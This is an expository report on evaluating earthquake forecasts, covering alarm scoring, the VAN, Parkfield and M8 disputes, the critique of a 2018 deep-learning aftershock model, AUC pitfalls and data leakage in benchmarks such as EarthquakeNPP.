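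Lowering the magnitude threshold has the same effect as enlarging the area. With a Gutenberg–Richter $b$ of 1, lowering the threshold by 0.3 doubles the number of qualifying earthquakes, and lowering it by 0.7 multiplies the number by five. *Predicting Predictable* warns that forecasters are also tempted to count earthquakes from just below their stated range because measured magnitudes are uncertain. A strict test excludes these near misses from its statistics, though they may encourage the forecaster.

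The formula ignores aftershocks, so an alarm issued just after a large earthquake is easier to get right than $p_0$ implies.

### Alarms, probabilities and the Molchan diagram

An alarm is a statement that at least one target earthquake will occur in a certain area and period. Forecasters can turn probabilities into alarms by raising one wherever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, but they lose information. ICEF describes a small area where the chance of an earthquake rises from 0.01% to 1% after some possible foreshocks. That hundredfold increase may matter to a hospital or a fire service, but few people would raise an alarm at 1%. Jackson adds that testing the probabilities directly separates the scientific question from the policy question of when to alert the public. The agency can test QuakeGen's expected numbers directly, using the scores for probabilities explained in a later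 section.

Many older methods produce only alarms, and scoring them takes two numbers. The fraction of earthquakes missed is not enough because, as Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, points out, a permanent alarm for the whole region misses nothing. The Molchan diagram therefore plots the fraction of events missed, $\nu$, against the fraction of space and time under alarm, $\tau$. A forecaster who never raises an alarm is at $\tau=0$, $\nu=1$, and one who always does is at $\tau=1$, $\nu=0$. Random alarms fall on average along the diagonal between those corners, where

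$$\nu = 1 - \tau$$

and a forecaster with skill falls below it.

In the earlier example of a region with 12 earthquakes a year, if alarms cover a quarter of the region's space and time and catch six earthquakes, then $\tau$ is 0.25 and $\nu$ is 0.5. Random alarms of that extent would catch three on average, so the forecaster did twice as well as chance. Kagan calls this ratio, $(1-\nu)/\tau$, the probability gain. But random alarms would catch six or more about 5% of the time, so a year like this is only modest evidence of skill. For a method that ranks places and times by danger, Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, vary the threshold to trace a curve and use the area above it as a score from 0 to 1. The diagonal, which represents random alarms, scores one half.

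Measuring $\tau$ is difficult because most strong earthquakes happen in a small part of the map. Someone who put a fifth of the area under alarm, all of it along active faults, could catch most of them without knowing anything about timing. Testers can reduce this problem by weighting each place by its usual rate of earthquakes, but Molchan (2010), in *Space–Time Earthquake Prediction*, notes that $\tau$ has no unique definition. Testers therefore also have to fix the weighting beforehand.

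### VAN: a dispute about what had been predicted

In the early 1980s, the Greek physicist Panayiotis Varotsos and two colleagues began announcing earthquake predictions based on the VAN method, named after their initials. They measured voltages in the ground and believed that certain transient signals preceded earthquakes. By their count, they predicted 10 of the 14 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in Greece between January 1987 and June 1995.

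Other seismologists disputed the count. Stavrakakis, in *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized* (*Physics Today*, June 1998), attributed the apparent successes to chance and Greece's high seismic activity. In the same exchange, Geller and colleagues pointed out that some announcements gave no numerical location, magnitude or time, and almost none gave a margin of error or an expiry date. The claimed warning time had also grown, from minutes or hours in 1981 to a month or two. The group had issued 63 announcements predicting 94 earthquakes in eight and a half years. At two months each, 63 alarms would last a total of ten and a half years.

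Another critic in the exchange, Stavros Anagnostopoulos, wrote that Greece has a magnitude 5.5 earthquake about every two months. By the formula above, a two-month alarm for the whole country would have a 63% chance of success by luck.

Varotsos and two colleagues replied that their alarms were much narrower than that. They gave tolerances of 0.7 magnitude units and about 100 kilometers, and calculated that a forecaster guessing locations would need around 30 tries to hit one epicenter in an area 1,000 kilometers square. This is a fair objection to treating Greece as a single target, but earthquakes are not spread evenly over the square, so a guesser who started with the active parts would need fewer tries.

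Varotsos and colleagues also objected to a rule from their critics, Geller and colleagues, that a small earthquake fitting a vague announcement should end the alarm. The rule was meant to keep them from waiting for a bigger earthquake, but they answered that it would reject even a perfect prediction of a magnitude 7 earthquake if a small one came first. Both concerns were reasonable, and stating a magnitude range would have resolved them, since a magnitude 5 earthquake cannot fulfill a prediction of 6.3 to 7.7.

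Kagan's test shows how much depended on the missing rules. It used 28 alarms from 1987 to 1989 and the group's own criteria, which the group had revised after the earthquakes. Seven of 36 eligible earthquakes fell inside an alarm, against 3.26 expected by chance. On a Molchan diagram this is a miss fraction of 81% at an alarm fraction of 9%, somewhat below the diagonal. Whether the result was significant depended on the catalog and on how Kagan removed aftershocks:

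| Catalog and treatment of aftershocks | Earthquakes inside alarms | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Greek catalog, all earthquakes | 7 | 3.6% |
| International catalog, all earthquakes | 6 | 10–12% |
| Greek catalog, short aftershock window | 6 | 3.3% |
| Greek catalog, longer aftershock window | 3 | 35% |

Kagan also tried raising an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, without using electrical measurements. After a little tuning, this method also predicted seven earthquakes, with only 2.2 expected by chance.

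At least one independent test favored the group. *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* (Aceves, Park and Strauss, 1996) compared the predictions with random draws from the record of past earthquakes. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) quote its conclusion that VAN had a "significantly higher prediction rate" than the random draws. The group also cited James Lighthill, who chaired a review of the method at the Royal Society in 1995. Lighthill reported that the seismologist Hiroo Kanamori thought the group seemed to have identified useful precursors to the largest Greek earthquakes.

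In *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, Jackson (1996) considered such tests premature. A method that switches alarms on and off should come with a numerical description of the triggering signal, a numerical description of the predicted earthquake, and full records of the alarms, the predicted earthquakes and the unpredicted ones. VAN did not meet the first two requirements, so every published evaluation had involved subjective decisions made afterward. Jackson's explanation of the dispute seems the best one. The tests did not refute the idea that electrical signals precede some earthquakes, and Kagan left that possibility open but concluded that any link must be weak. By 2011, ICEF had concluded that later testing had not validated the group's optimistic claims.

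### Parkfield: an official forecast that failed

Six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, in central California, from 1857 to 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that the next would come within five years of 1988. According to the California Integrated Seismic Network, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council endorsed the forecast that year, and the USGS notified the state. The USGS put the probability of an earthquake before January 1993 at 95% and installed instruments throughout the area.

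No such earthquake occurred. The window had a clear end, so CISN can say that the timing "clearly failed". Other parts of the forecast were less clear, and Jackson complains that nobody had rigorously defined the predicted earthquake. Success would not have proved much, because even if Parkfield earthquakes occurred at random, once every 22 years on average, a ten-year window would contain at least one 37% of the time.

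Most of the scientists involved responded by keeping the theory and adjusting its parameters. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that this was not a late success, because the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one and a simple model without any cycle would also have led people to expect it. If earthquakes had occurred randomly at the old average rate, the probability of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 would have been about 59%.

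The delay comes close to refuting the theory in its original form, though a less regular cycle could still be consistent with it. The forecasters assumed that intervals had a standard deviation of only 4.4 years, about 20% of the average. The actual interval was 38 years, more than three and a half standard deviations above the average.

### The Keilis-Borok group's alarm for southern California

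Vladimir Keilis-Borok of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a group that searched catalogs for chains of small earthquakes and then for other patterns around each chain, a method they called Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP). In early 2004 they announced that an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more would strike by 5 September in an area including parts of the Mojave Desert and the Coachella and Imperial valleys. Lee reported in *New method predicts earthquake in SoCal* (2004) that a state council of scientists thought the method "appears to be a legitimate approach in earthquake prediction research". After the deadline passed, Lee reported in *Predicted California quake never occurs* (2004) that the prediction had failed.

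This alarm specified a magnitude, an area and an end date, and it failed. Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, estimated that it had a 9% chance of succeeding by luck. But Keilis-Borok had given it only a 50% chance of success, so its failure was weak evidence against the method. The probability of failure was 91% if the alarm had no predictive value and 50% if Keilis-Borok's estimate was right, a ratio of less than two to one.

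The announcement had attracted attention because the group claimed to have predicted two earthquakes in 2003, one of magnitude 8 off Hokkaido, Japan, in September and one of magnitude 6.5 at San Simeon, California, in December. Zechar and Zhuang found that neither prediction had been complete. The group first presented the Japanese alarm in July 2003 as a fit to an earthquake that had already happened, and gave no duration or magnitude range. The Californian prediction was a memo to colleagues that used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake" and gave no explicit time window.

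Zechar and Zhuang scored all 29 alarms that the group had announced by 2009 as bets. Each alarm stakes one credit of reputation, lost if no earthquake comes. If one does come, the forecaster gains

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success by luck. The 63% alarm of the earlier example would earn 0.59 credits and the 86% alarm only 0.16, so a forecaster gains little by widening the area. Random betting breaks even on average if the probabilities are right.

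Under a generous reading, the group gained 84.4 credits, and fewer than one in 10,000 simulated gamblers did better. Under a strict reading, it lost 4.15, and about 94% of them did better. The difference came from four alarms. San Simeon was worth 43 credits, and the Japanese alarm of 2003 a little over two. For an alarm in Italy, the group had announced a moment magnitude of at least 5.5, but the earthquake measured 5.2 on that scale and 5.7 on another. The group explained that it had developed the method with a catalog's "official magnitude", the largest of the available estimates. In the fourth case, a Japanese earthquake struck before the group had declared the alarm that would have covered it, which the group attributed to late catalog data. Both explanations are plausible, but even if they are true, neither alarm was a successful prediction made in advance.

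Seven of the 14 target earthquakes, including the one at L'Aquila, fell outside every alarm. Zechar and Zhuang did not count these as misses, because the group had never said that the absence of an alarm meant safety. They concede that some readers may find this uncomfortable. An agency that relied on the alarms would have considered all seven misses, so it should insist on a rule for interpreting the absence of an alarm before the test starts.

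### M8: clear rules and a long test

Keilis-Borok and Vladimir Kossobokov had earlier developed M8, an algorithm that looks for changes in seismic activity within large circles and declares five-year "times of increased probability". For past earthquakes, its alarms covered only 20% of the available space and time but included 39 of 44 strong earthquakes. Jackson objected that these figures did not account for how earthquakes concentrate in a few active zones. It was also unclear whether the probability was increased relative to other places or to other times in the same place, and by how much.

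Healy and Kossobokov (1992), in *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8*, set out a forward test of M8 because studies of past earthquakes are "notoriously subject to success-enhancement through hindsight". The first results supported this concern. Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey (1997), in *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm*, report that the configuration used in the test would have predicted eight of ten strong earthquakes between 1985 and mid-1991, which random alarms would match in 2.87% of trials. In the four years after the test began, it predicted five of nine, which random alarms would match in 53% of trials. Nine earthquakes are too few to show that M8 had no skill, but the forward test did not reproduce the apparent skill of the earlier period.

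The developers kept the test running and issued new alarms every six months. The record now looks better for the very largest earthquakes. By 2016 they counted 15 of 23 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more inside alarms that covered less than 30% of space and time, weighted by where earthquakes had struck before. Random alarms would do that well at most about once in 2,000 trials. This is the strongest record of the four cases, and the rules were public from the start. But the developers did the scoring themselves, and beating random alarms does not show that M8 can beat a model that accounts for earthquake clustering. The alarm circles for magnitude 8, with a radius of 667 kilometers, are also too large to evacuate.

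Fixing the territory also mattered. In 2016 strong earthquakes struck New Zealand and southern Chile, outside the area that the developers had accepted in 1992 for magnitudes of 7.5 and above. A later paper with nearly the same title as the 1997 one, *Testing an Earthquake Prediction Algorithm*, reports that records there had since become good enough to run M8, and that M8 gave alarms in both places. The paper concludes that the test territory could expand. That is reasonable for future earthquakes, but the two in 2016 can't count as successes of the original test.

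### A retracted paper

An earthquake prediction fails when its time window closes without the predicted earthquake. Editors can retract a paper even if no prediction has failed. *Improving earthquake prediction accuracy in Los Angeles with machine learning* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), by Cemil Emre Yavas and three colleagues, described a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for estimating the largest magnitude to expect. PreventionWeb's summary of the same title gave the model's accuracy as 97.97%, using 15 of 21 features that the researchers had derived from past earthquakes.

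The editors retracted the paper on 20 April 2026. An independent assessment found that the high accuracy it reported depended on "an inappropriate data-splitting approach for a time-dependent task" (Yavas, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*). When the data were split in chronological order, the results did not support the paper's conclusions, and the researchers could not supply further validation. Yavas disagrees with the retraction.

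The retraction removes the paper's evidence that the model can forecast earthquakes in Los Angeles, but it does not show that the model has no skill. Showing that would require a test on new earthquakes with a stated area, period and magnitude range.

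## Choosing the forecast to beat, and the 2018 aftershock network

Even a forecast with a precise area, period and magnitude range can score well without skill. If a region has an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in two weeks out of every hundred, someone who always forecasts a quiet week will be right 98% of the time. A score means little until the tester compares it with that of a reference forecast, the simpler or established forecast that a new model must beat. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) point out that forecasting rain for tomorrow whenever it rains today works pretty well, so a meteorologist who can't do better is of little use.

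### From a uniform rate to ETAS

Earthquake forecasters commonly use three reference forecasts. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to beat, and its last column gives a way to beat each one without discovering anything new about earthquakes.

| Reference forecast | What it assumes | An easy way to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate | Earthquakes are equally likely everywhere in the region and at all times | Know where the active faults are |
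| Smoothed past seismicity | Earthquakes are likeliest near earlier ones, at a rate that never changes | Raise the forecast after every earthquake |
| ETAS | Each earthquake also raises the rate nearby for a while | Know which way the fault runs |

Many methods look skillful when compared with a uniform earthquake rate. In 1987 the seismologists Wyss and Burford reported that they had predicted a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead, and put the chance of success by luck below 5%. Luen and Stark point out that this figure assumes earthquakes occur at random, evenly across the study area and over time.

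A smoothed map of past seismicity is much harder to beat than it looks. Zechar and Jordan compared two more elaborate models with such a map. One was based on pattern recognition, and the other was the USGS's national hazard map, which includes explicit information about faults. Neither did significantly better than the smoothed map. Alim found something similar with a neural network for weekly earthquake counts. The network beat a linear model until Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each map cell. The constant reflects the cell's usual earthquake rate, which is roughly what a smoothed map contains.

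ETAS is the hardest of the three to beat because it also accounts for clustering in time. A model that beats a smoothed map but loses to ETAS may have learned only that earthquakes tend to be followed by more earthquakes.

Many researchers have skipped the comparison. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reviewed 77 papers, virtually all of which reported positive results. Only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and in most of those the baseline was another machine-learning method, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own.

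To see how well a crude method could do, Mignan and Broccardo simulated earthquakes with ETAS, leaving out any foreshocks that could signal a coming mainshock. Their method used only the Gutenberg–Richter law, fitted to recent activity, to forecast whether a large earthquake would occur in the next 100 days. Its best score, measured as the share of earthquakes it caught minus its rate of false alarms, was 0.67. A neural network for Taiwan had scored 0.303 on the same measure. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the simulated regions differed up to a hundredfold in activity and busy regions are easy to tell from quiet ones. But the simulation does show that a method can get a respectable score even when the data contain no hidden precursor.

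### An alarm after every large earthquake

The Taiwan network's developers had compared it with randomized catalogs, on which it scored no more than 0.065. Luen and Stark explain why beating randomized data can be easy. They applied a simple rule to the 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more that occurred worldwide from 2000 to 2004. After each one, the rule predicted another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers. To avoid crediting the rule for ordinary aftershocks, they did not count an earthquake that followed a larger one within the same time and distance.

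The rule predicted 85 earthquakes. Luen and Stark kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times. No shuffle produced more than 48 successes, so by this test the rule is significant at the 0.1% level. Its alarms covered at most 0.036% of the available space and time and caught about 4% of the earthquakes, a probability gain of more than 100. But the rule uses only the fact that earthquakes cluster.

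The shuffling causes the problem because it removes the clustering from the earthquakes but not from the alarms. If the earthquakes had come at other times, the rule would have raised its alarms at other times too. Comparing the rain rule's success in the real calendar with its success when the days are in random order could make it look impressive in the same way. Luen and Stark make a similar objection to a 1999 paper in which Kossobokov and colleagues put the significance of M8's successes with the largest Pacific earthquakes above 99%.

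They propose leaving the earthquakes as they happened and counting how many the simple rule would have predicted. Kagan had done this for the VAN predictions, with the result described earlier. Stark's version for VAN adds a biased coin, tossed after each earthquake to decide whether to raise an alarm. The bias controls how many alarms the rule raises, so a tester can match the forecaster's number of alarms. ETAS is an even more demanding comparison because it gives graded rates instead of all-or-nothing alarms.

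### The 2018 network

*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, by DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in August 2018 and reported that a neural network could forecast where aftershocks would occur far better than the usual physical criterion. *Nature* headlined its news story *Artificial Intelligence Nails Predictions of Earthquake Aftershocks*, and *Scientific American* reprinted the story.

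When a fault slips, it changes the stress in the surrounding rock. Six numbers describe the change at any point, one for squeezing or stretching along each of three perpendicular directions and three for shear. For 199 large earthquakes, DeVries and colleagues divided the rock around the fault into cells 5 kilometers on a side and calculated the stress change at the center of each cell from published models of how the fault had slipped. The network's twelve inputs were the absolute values of the six numbers and the same six values with a minus sign, which add no information. It output a probability that the cell would have at least one aftershock, without using information about neighboring cells.

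Between input and output were six layers of 50 artificial neurons. Each neuron has a weight for every number it receives plus one constant, so the count of adjustable parameters is

$$(12\cdot 50+50)+5\,(50\cdot 50+50)+(50+1)=13{,}451$$

The network trained on more than 131,000 pairs of mainshocks and aftershocks, and the researchers tested it on more than 30,000 others. Its rival was the Coulomb failure criterion, which says that aftershocks are likelier where

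$$\Delta\tau-\mu\,(\Delta\sigma-\Delta p)>0$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the change in shear stress in the direction a nearby fault would slip, $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in the pressure clamping that fault shut, $\Delta p$ is the change in fluid pressure in the rock, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. To use the criterion, a seismologist has to assume the orientation of nearby faults, which is often unknown.

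DeVries and colleagues compared the network with the Coulomb criterion by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of aftershock cells that a forecast flags against the share of empty cells that it flags, as the threshold for flagging falls. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion 0.583.

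### One neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the result and then replaced the network with a single neuron, which statisticians know as logistic regression. Its one input, $x$, was a simple measure of stress such as the sum of the six absolute values, and it had two parameters to fit:

$$\Pr(\text{aftershock in cell})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)}}$$

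It scored 0.85. They then dropped stress altogether and used two quantities that seismologists can estimate soon after an earthquake, the distance $r$ from the cell to the part of the fault that broke and the average slip $d$ on the fault, both in meters. The exponent in brackets became

$$10.18-2.32\log_{10}r+1.16\log_{10}d$$

and the score rose to 0.86.

| Forecast | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
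|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb criterion | Stress change on assumed faults | none | 0.58 |
| Network of DeVries and colleagues | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | Sum of absolute stress values | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | Distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The difference between 0.85 and 0.86 is probably too small to matter, because the test covered only 57 mainshocks and neighboring cells around the same fault are far from independent. But the equation is easy to interpret. Converting the logarithms shows that the odds of an aftershock are almost exactly inversely proportional to distance, with an exponent of $2.32/2.303\approx1.01$, and rise with about the square root of the slip. Seismologists had long known that aftershocks thin out with distance from the fault in roughly this way.

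The sign of a stress change indicates whether the rock is being pushed toward failure or away from it, and the Coulomb criterion uses this to mark out zones around a fault where aftershocks should be rare. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which left the network with little to learn from except distance from the fault, scaled by the size of the slip, as Mignan and Broccardo explain in their review. The network's maps therefore show aftershocks spreading out from all around the fault, much as the one-neuron maps do.

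*Nature* published Mignan and Broccardo's criticism, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in October 2019. Brendan Meade, the senior author of the 2018 paper, replied that it was nothing new. He called it a core result of the original paper that the network "can be closely approximated by a simpler model", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*. His reply is partly fair, because DeVries and colleagues had reported that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's output. But they also credited machine learning with improving the forecasts, and Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same group had obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from the same simple measures in 2017, without a deep network.

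The extra 13,449 parameters did not improve accuracy on this problem, so the case for a deep network failed. Under Rudin's rule, nobody should use the network where the neuron is available. Mignan went further and told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", but a badly overfitted network should have done worse than the neuron on held-out earthquakes. The scores show only that the network was needlessly complicated. *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) attributes this to the data, a table with only twelve inputs for each cell, whereas deep learning suits images and waveforms with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

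### Shah's complaint about the data

In *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), the data scientist Rajiv Shah separately alleged that information about the test data had leaked into the training, and noted as a warning sign that the network scored much higher on the test data than on the data it had trained on. Shah also complained that nobody had checked whether a simpler model would do. In January 2019 *Nature* declined to correct the paper, on the grounds that its main concern was with insight into nature and "not with details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade wrote to the journal that the concerns had no scientific foundation and that they had achieved their goal, which was "to gain some insight into aftershock location patterns".

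Leakage was a real possibility because the database of fault slip often has several models of the same earthquake. A later study drew 289 models from it that covered only 130 earthquakes. Splitting such models at random could easily put the same earthquake in both the training and test sets. The fact that the test score was higher than the training score is weaker evidence of leakage, because leakage usually raises a test score toward the training score, not past it. A test set that happened to contain easier earthquakes would explain the gap at least as well.

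The one-neuron result limits how much any leak could matter. A model with two parameters can't memorize individual earthquakes, and it scored 0.85 on the same test, so most of that score must come from a real pattern. If the deep network did benefit from leakage, its score without leakage would be lower than 0.849, and the case for using a deep network would be even weaker. Shah was still right about the principle, because the claim to insight rested on how well the network forecast, which made the details of the test part of the evidence.

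### How AUC flatters forecasts of rare events

A forecast with an AUC of 0.85 can still be wrong about most of the cells where it predicts an aftershock. Only 5.4% of the cells to which the network gave a probability above one half had an aftershock, and the figure for the single neuron was the same.

Suppose a map has 100,000 cells, of which 2,000 have aftershocks. A forecast that flags 80% of the aftershock cells and 25% of the empty ones, which is typical of an AUC around 0.85, will flag 1,600 cells correctly and 24,500 wrongly. Only 6% of the flagged cells have aftershocks. If half of all cells had aftershocks, the same two rates would make 76% of the flags correct. The AUC would be identical in both cases, because it depends on the two rates and not on how rare aftershocks are, but the difference matters a great deal to an agency deciding where to send inspectors.

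AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, because the cells would stay in the same order. If the network's probabilities had been reliable, at least half of the cells with a predicted probability above 50% should have had aftershocks. Its probabilities were much too high because the researchers had trained it on equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, which made aftershocks look common. The neuron has the same defect. For a fault that slipped one meter, its equation gives a 71% chance of an aftershock in a cell 10 kilometers away and 33% at 50 kilometers, figures that nobody should quote to the public.

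A tester can even raise the score by enlarging the map. Take a forecast with an AUC of 0.70 near the fault, and add distant empty cells until they make up half of all the empty cells. If the forecast ranks every one of them below every aftershock cell, which takes no skill, the new score is

$$\tfrac12(0.70)+\tfrac12(1)=0.85$$

This is the uniform-rate problem in another form. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to a forecaster who doesn't know that aftershocks happen near the mainshock, which every seismologist knows. The useful comparison was between the network's AUC of 0.849 and the AUC of a forecast based on distance alone.

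### Whether the Coulomb criterion deserved its low score

The other finding of 2018, that simple stress measures beat the Coulomb criterion, did not depend on the network and has held up better. Sharma (2024), in *Integrated Approaches to Earthquake Forecasting*, describes a retest, first published with three colleagues in 2020, that used those 289 slip models. The team allowed for various fault orientations instead of assuming that all nearby faults lie the same way. This improved the Coulomb forecasts significantly, but the simple measures still ranked above them. The order stayed the same when the team changed the smallest aftershock counted, the size of the cells or the length of the aftershock period.

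Sharma and colleagues also tested how well each measure forecast the number of aftershocks in a cell, not just whether there were any. The simple measures again beat the Coulomb criterion, and they also beat the distance-and-slip formula, which had been the best at forecasting the aftershock area. So stress measures may contain information that distance lacks, which a yes-or-no test scored by AUC would not have shown.

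Part of the criterion's low score still comes from how AUC works. Cells near the fault with a large negative stress change rank at the bottom, below thousands of distant cells where almost nothing changed. An aftershock in one of these near-fault cells lowers the AUC by nearly as much as any single cell can. If the criterion ranked 70% of aftershock cells as well as the neuron does and put the other 30% at the bottom, its AUC would be about $0.7\times0.85\approx0.60$, close to the published 0.583. *On the Use of Statistical Tests for Evaluating Spatial Earthquake Forecasts* reports that even a "perfect" Coulomb forecast barely beats one with no information on this kind of test, and that as few as four earthquakes in the negative zones erase the advantage. A seismologist might still value a forecast that correctly marks most of a large zone as quiet.

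Mignan suggests another reason. If the calculation assumed that the mainshock had released all the stress in the region, the Coulomb forecast would be positive all around the fault and might also score about 0.85. Mignan calls this speculation, and it would need to be tested.

The plain criterion was the wrong forecast to beat. Mignan and Broccardo cite work from 2014 in which Coulomb models alone did worse than statistical ones, and helped only when combined with them and with good data on the fault rupture. A 2021 conference talk, *Spatial Clustering of Aftershocks Impacts the Performance of Physics-Based Earthquake Forecasting Models*, started from the observation that physics-based models rarely outperform statistical ones in prospective tests. But *The predictive skills of elastic Coulomb rate-and-state aftershock forecasts* (2020) reports that more elaborate recent Coulomb models, which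 allow for variation in the faults and the stress field, perform about as well as the standard statistical models. Beating one of those Coulomb models, or ETAS, would have been much stronger evidence for the network.

### Why interpreting the network did not expose the weak rival

DeVries and colleagues partly explained their network by comparing its output with known physical quantities. They found three close matches: the sum of absolute stress changes, the largest change in shear stress, and the von Mises criterion, which describes stress in materials such as metals. Daniel Trugman, a seismologist at Los Alamos, told a reporter that the algorithm was "telling us something fundamental about the complex processes" behind earthquake triggering.

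If one number reproduces 98% of a network's output, that number is a rival forecast, and the next step is to test what the network adds to it. DeVries and colleagues treated the three stress measures as explanations of the network and kept the Coulomb criterion as their main comparison. All three measures shrink with distance from the fault, so a network that had learned little more than distance would closely match any of them. Interpreting the network showed what it had computed, but only comparing it with a forecast based on distance could show that seismologists already knew most of it.

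These quantities may control earthquake triggering, as the paper suggests, but the AUC isn't evidence that they do, because a formula that doesn't use stress forecasts the same cells equally well.

QuakeGen's published comparison has a similar weakness. At Noto, any method that used the fault's direction would have beaten the Reasenberg–Jones model's circular forecast, and the early aftershocks that QuakeGen takes as input may already reveal that direction. The agency should run ETAS on the same early aftershocks and use them to make a simple map that spreads the expected aftershocks around those already recorded. It should require QuakeGen to beat both before crediting it with more than detecting the fault's direction.

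## Keeping the outcome out of the model

Comparing QuakeGen with ETAS on past earthquakes is fair only if neither model has had any information about how those earthquakes turned out. Leakage occurs when such information reaches a model or its designer before the forecast is final. It raises the score on old earthquakes without improving forecasts of new ones. A large network can memorize many more outcomes than ETAS, which has only nine parameters, and its users can't tell from its weights whether it has learned a pattern or memorized a case.

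### How outcomes get in

| Route | How the outcome reaches the model | Protection in a test on past data |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or alternating periods | The model trains on what happened just after a test period | Train only on data from before the test period |
| Overlapping events | The same earthquake or the same days appear in both the training and test data | Keep each event on one side and leave a gap in time |
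| Revised data | The inputs include corrections and discoveries that came later | Use the data as they stood on the forecast date |
| Design choices | The developer keeps whatever settings work on the test years | Choose settings on earlier years and score the test years once |
| Pretraining | The model has already learned from text or data that contain the outcome | Use a model whose training data end before the test period |

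Shuffling is probably the easiest mistake to make, because it is standard practice for data without a time order. The retracted Los Angeles paper shows how it can inflate a score. Suppose a developer makes one row of data per day and asks the model whether a magnitude 4 earthquake will occur in the next 30 days. The answers for 1 June and 2 June cover 29 of the same days, so they are nearly always identical. If the developer puts a random 80% of the rows into the training set, the chance that a test day has at least one neighboring day in that set is $1-0.2^2=0.96$, and a model could do very well by copying the neighbor's answer. Splitting the rows by date removes most of the problem, but the answers for the last 29 training days still depend on events in the test period, so a gap between the two periods is also necessary. Critics of the 2018 aftershock network worried about another kind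 of overlap, in which several slip models of one earthquake might end up on both sides of the split.

Revised data are harder to notice. QuakeGen reads the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks before it forecasts. A researcher working in 2026 takes these from a catalog that analysts have had months or years to complete, but a forecaster on the day would have only the earthquakes located by then, and the shaking hides many small ones. Zhu suggests that a later version of QuakeGen could also read a map of known faults, but these maps are revised too. The Noto earthquake of 2024 broke a fault that nobody had recognized before, so a test on Noto with a current map would give the model part of the answer.

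### The Japanese benchmark and EarthquakeNPP

A data set that machine-learning researchers used for years to compare neural point processes had several of these problems. Like ETAS, a neural point process gives a rate of earthquakes that changes with every new event, but it uses a network to learn how past events affect the rate, whereas ETAS uses a fixed formula. In 2021 Ricky Chen, Brandon Amos and Maximilian Nickel introduced one such model and tested it on earthquakes in Japan from 1990 to 2020. They split the record into month-long segments and alternated these among training, validation (choosing settings) and testing.

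Stockman and colleagues object that this lets a model learn about a test period from what came after it. Suppose a mainshock strikes at the start of a test month and 1,000 aftershocks follow within 30 days. Under the Omori–Utsu law, with $p=1$ and a delay $c$ of 0.01 days, the number in the next 30 days will be about

$$1000\times\frac{\ln(60.01/30.01)}{\ln(30.01/0.01)}\approx 87$$

and most of them will be in the same places. If those later days are in the training set, the network can learn from the 87 aftershocks where the 1,000 were. No forecaster could have done so.

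Chen and colleagues also left out November 2010 to December 2011, because they considered the sequences in that period "too long" and "outliers". The period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan. Leaving it out may have made training easier, but it removed the case that matters most to anyone who issues forecasts. The choice depended on knowing the outcome, since nobody can exclude next year's outliers in advance. The data were also supposed to include earthquakes down to magnitude 2.5, but from 2009 the USGS recorded only those above 4.0 in its global data, so recorded activity would have dropped for purely administrative reasons. The comparison was weak too, because the classical statistical model forecast only the times of earthquakes, not their locations, and later papers that adopted the data set did not add a version that covered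 both.

EarthquakeNPP, the replacement that Stockman and colleagues built from Californian catalogs, splits the data by date. For the whole of California, models are trained on data from 1981 to 1997, validated on data from 1998 to 2006, and tested on the 23,059 earthquakes from 2007 to January 2020. Data from 1971 to 1980 serve only as history. The dataset retains large sequences, including the one that followed the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010.

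Stockman and colleagues then tested five neural point processes, all of which had come with favorable claims about earthquake forecasting, and none outperformed ETAS. Three of the networks give explicit probabilities. Some of these came close to ETAS or slightly beat it on the timing of earthquakes in particular data sets, but ETAS forecast locations better in every data set. The other two only generate simulated earthquakes, so they ran 10,000 simulations for each test day and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes was plausible. A correct model would pass this check on about 95% of days. For California as a whole, ETAS passed on only 85% of days, and the two networks passed on 72% and 70%. In the southern California data, one of the networks failed every day.

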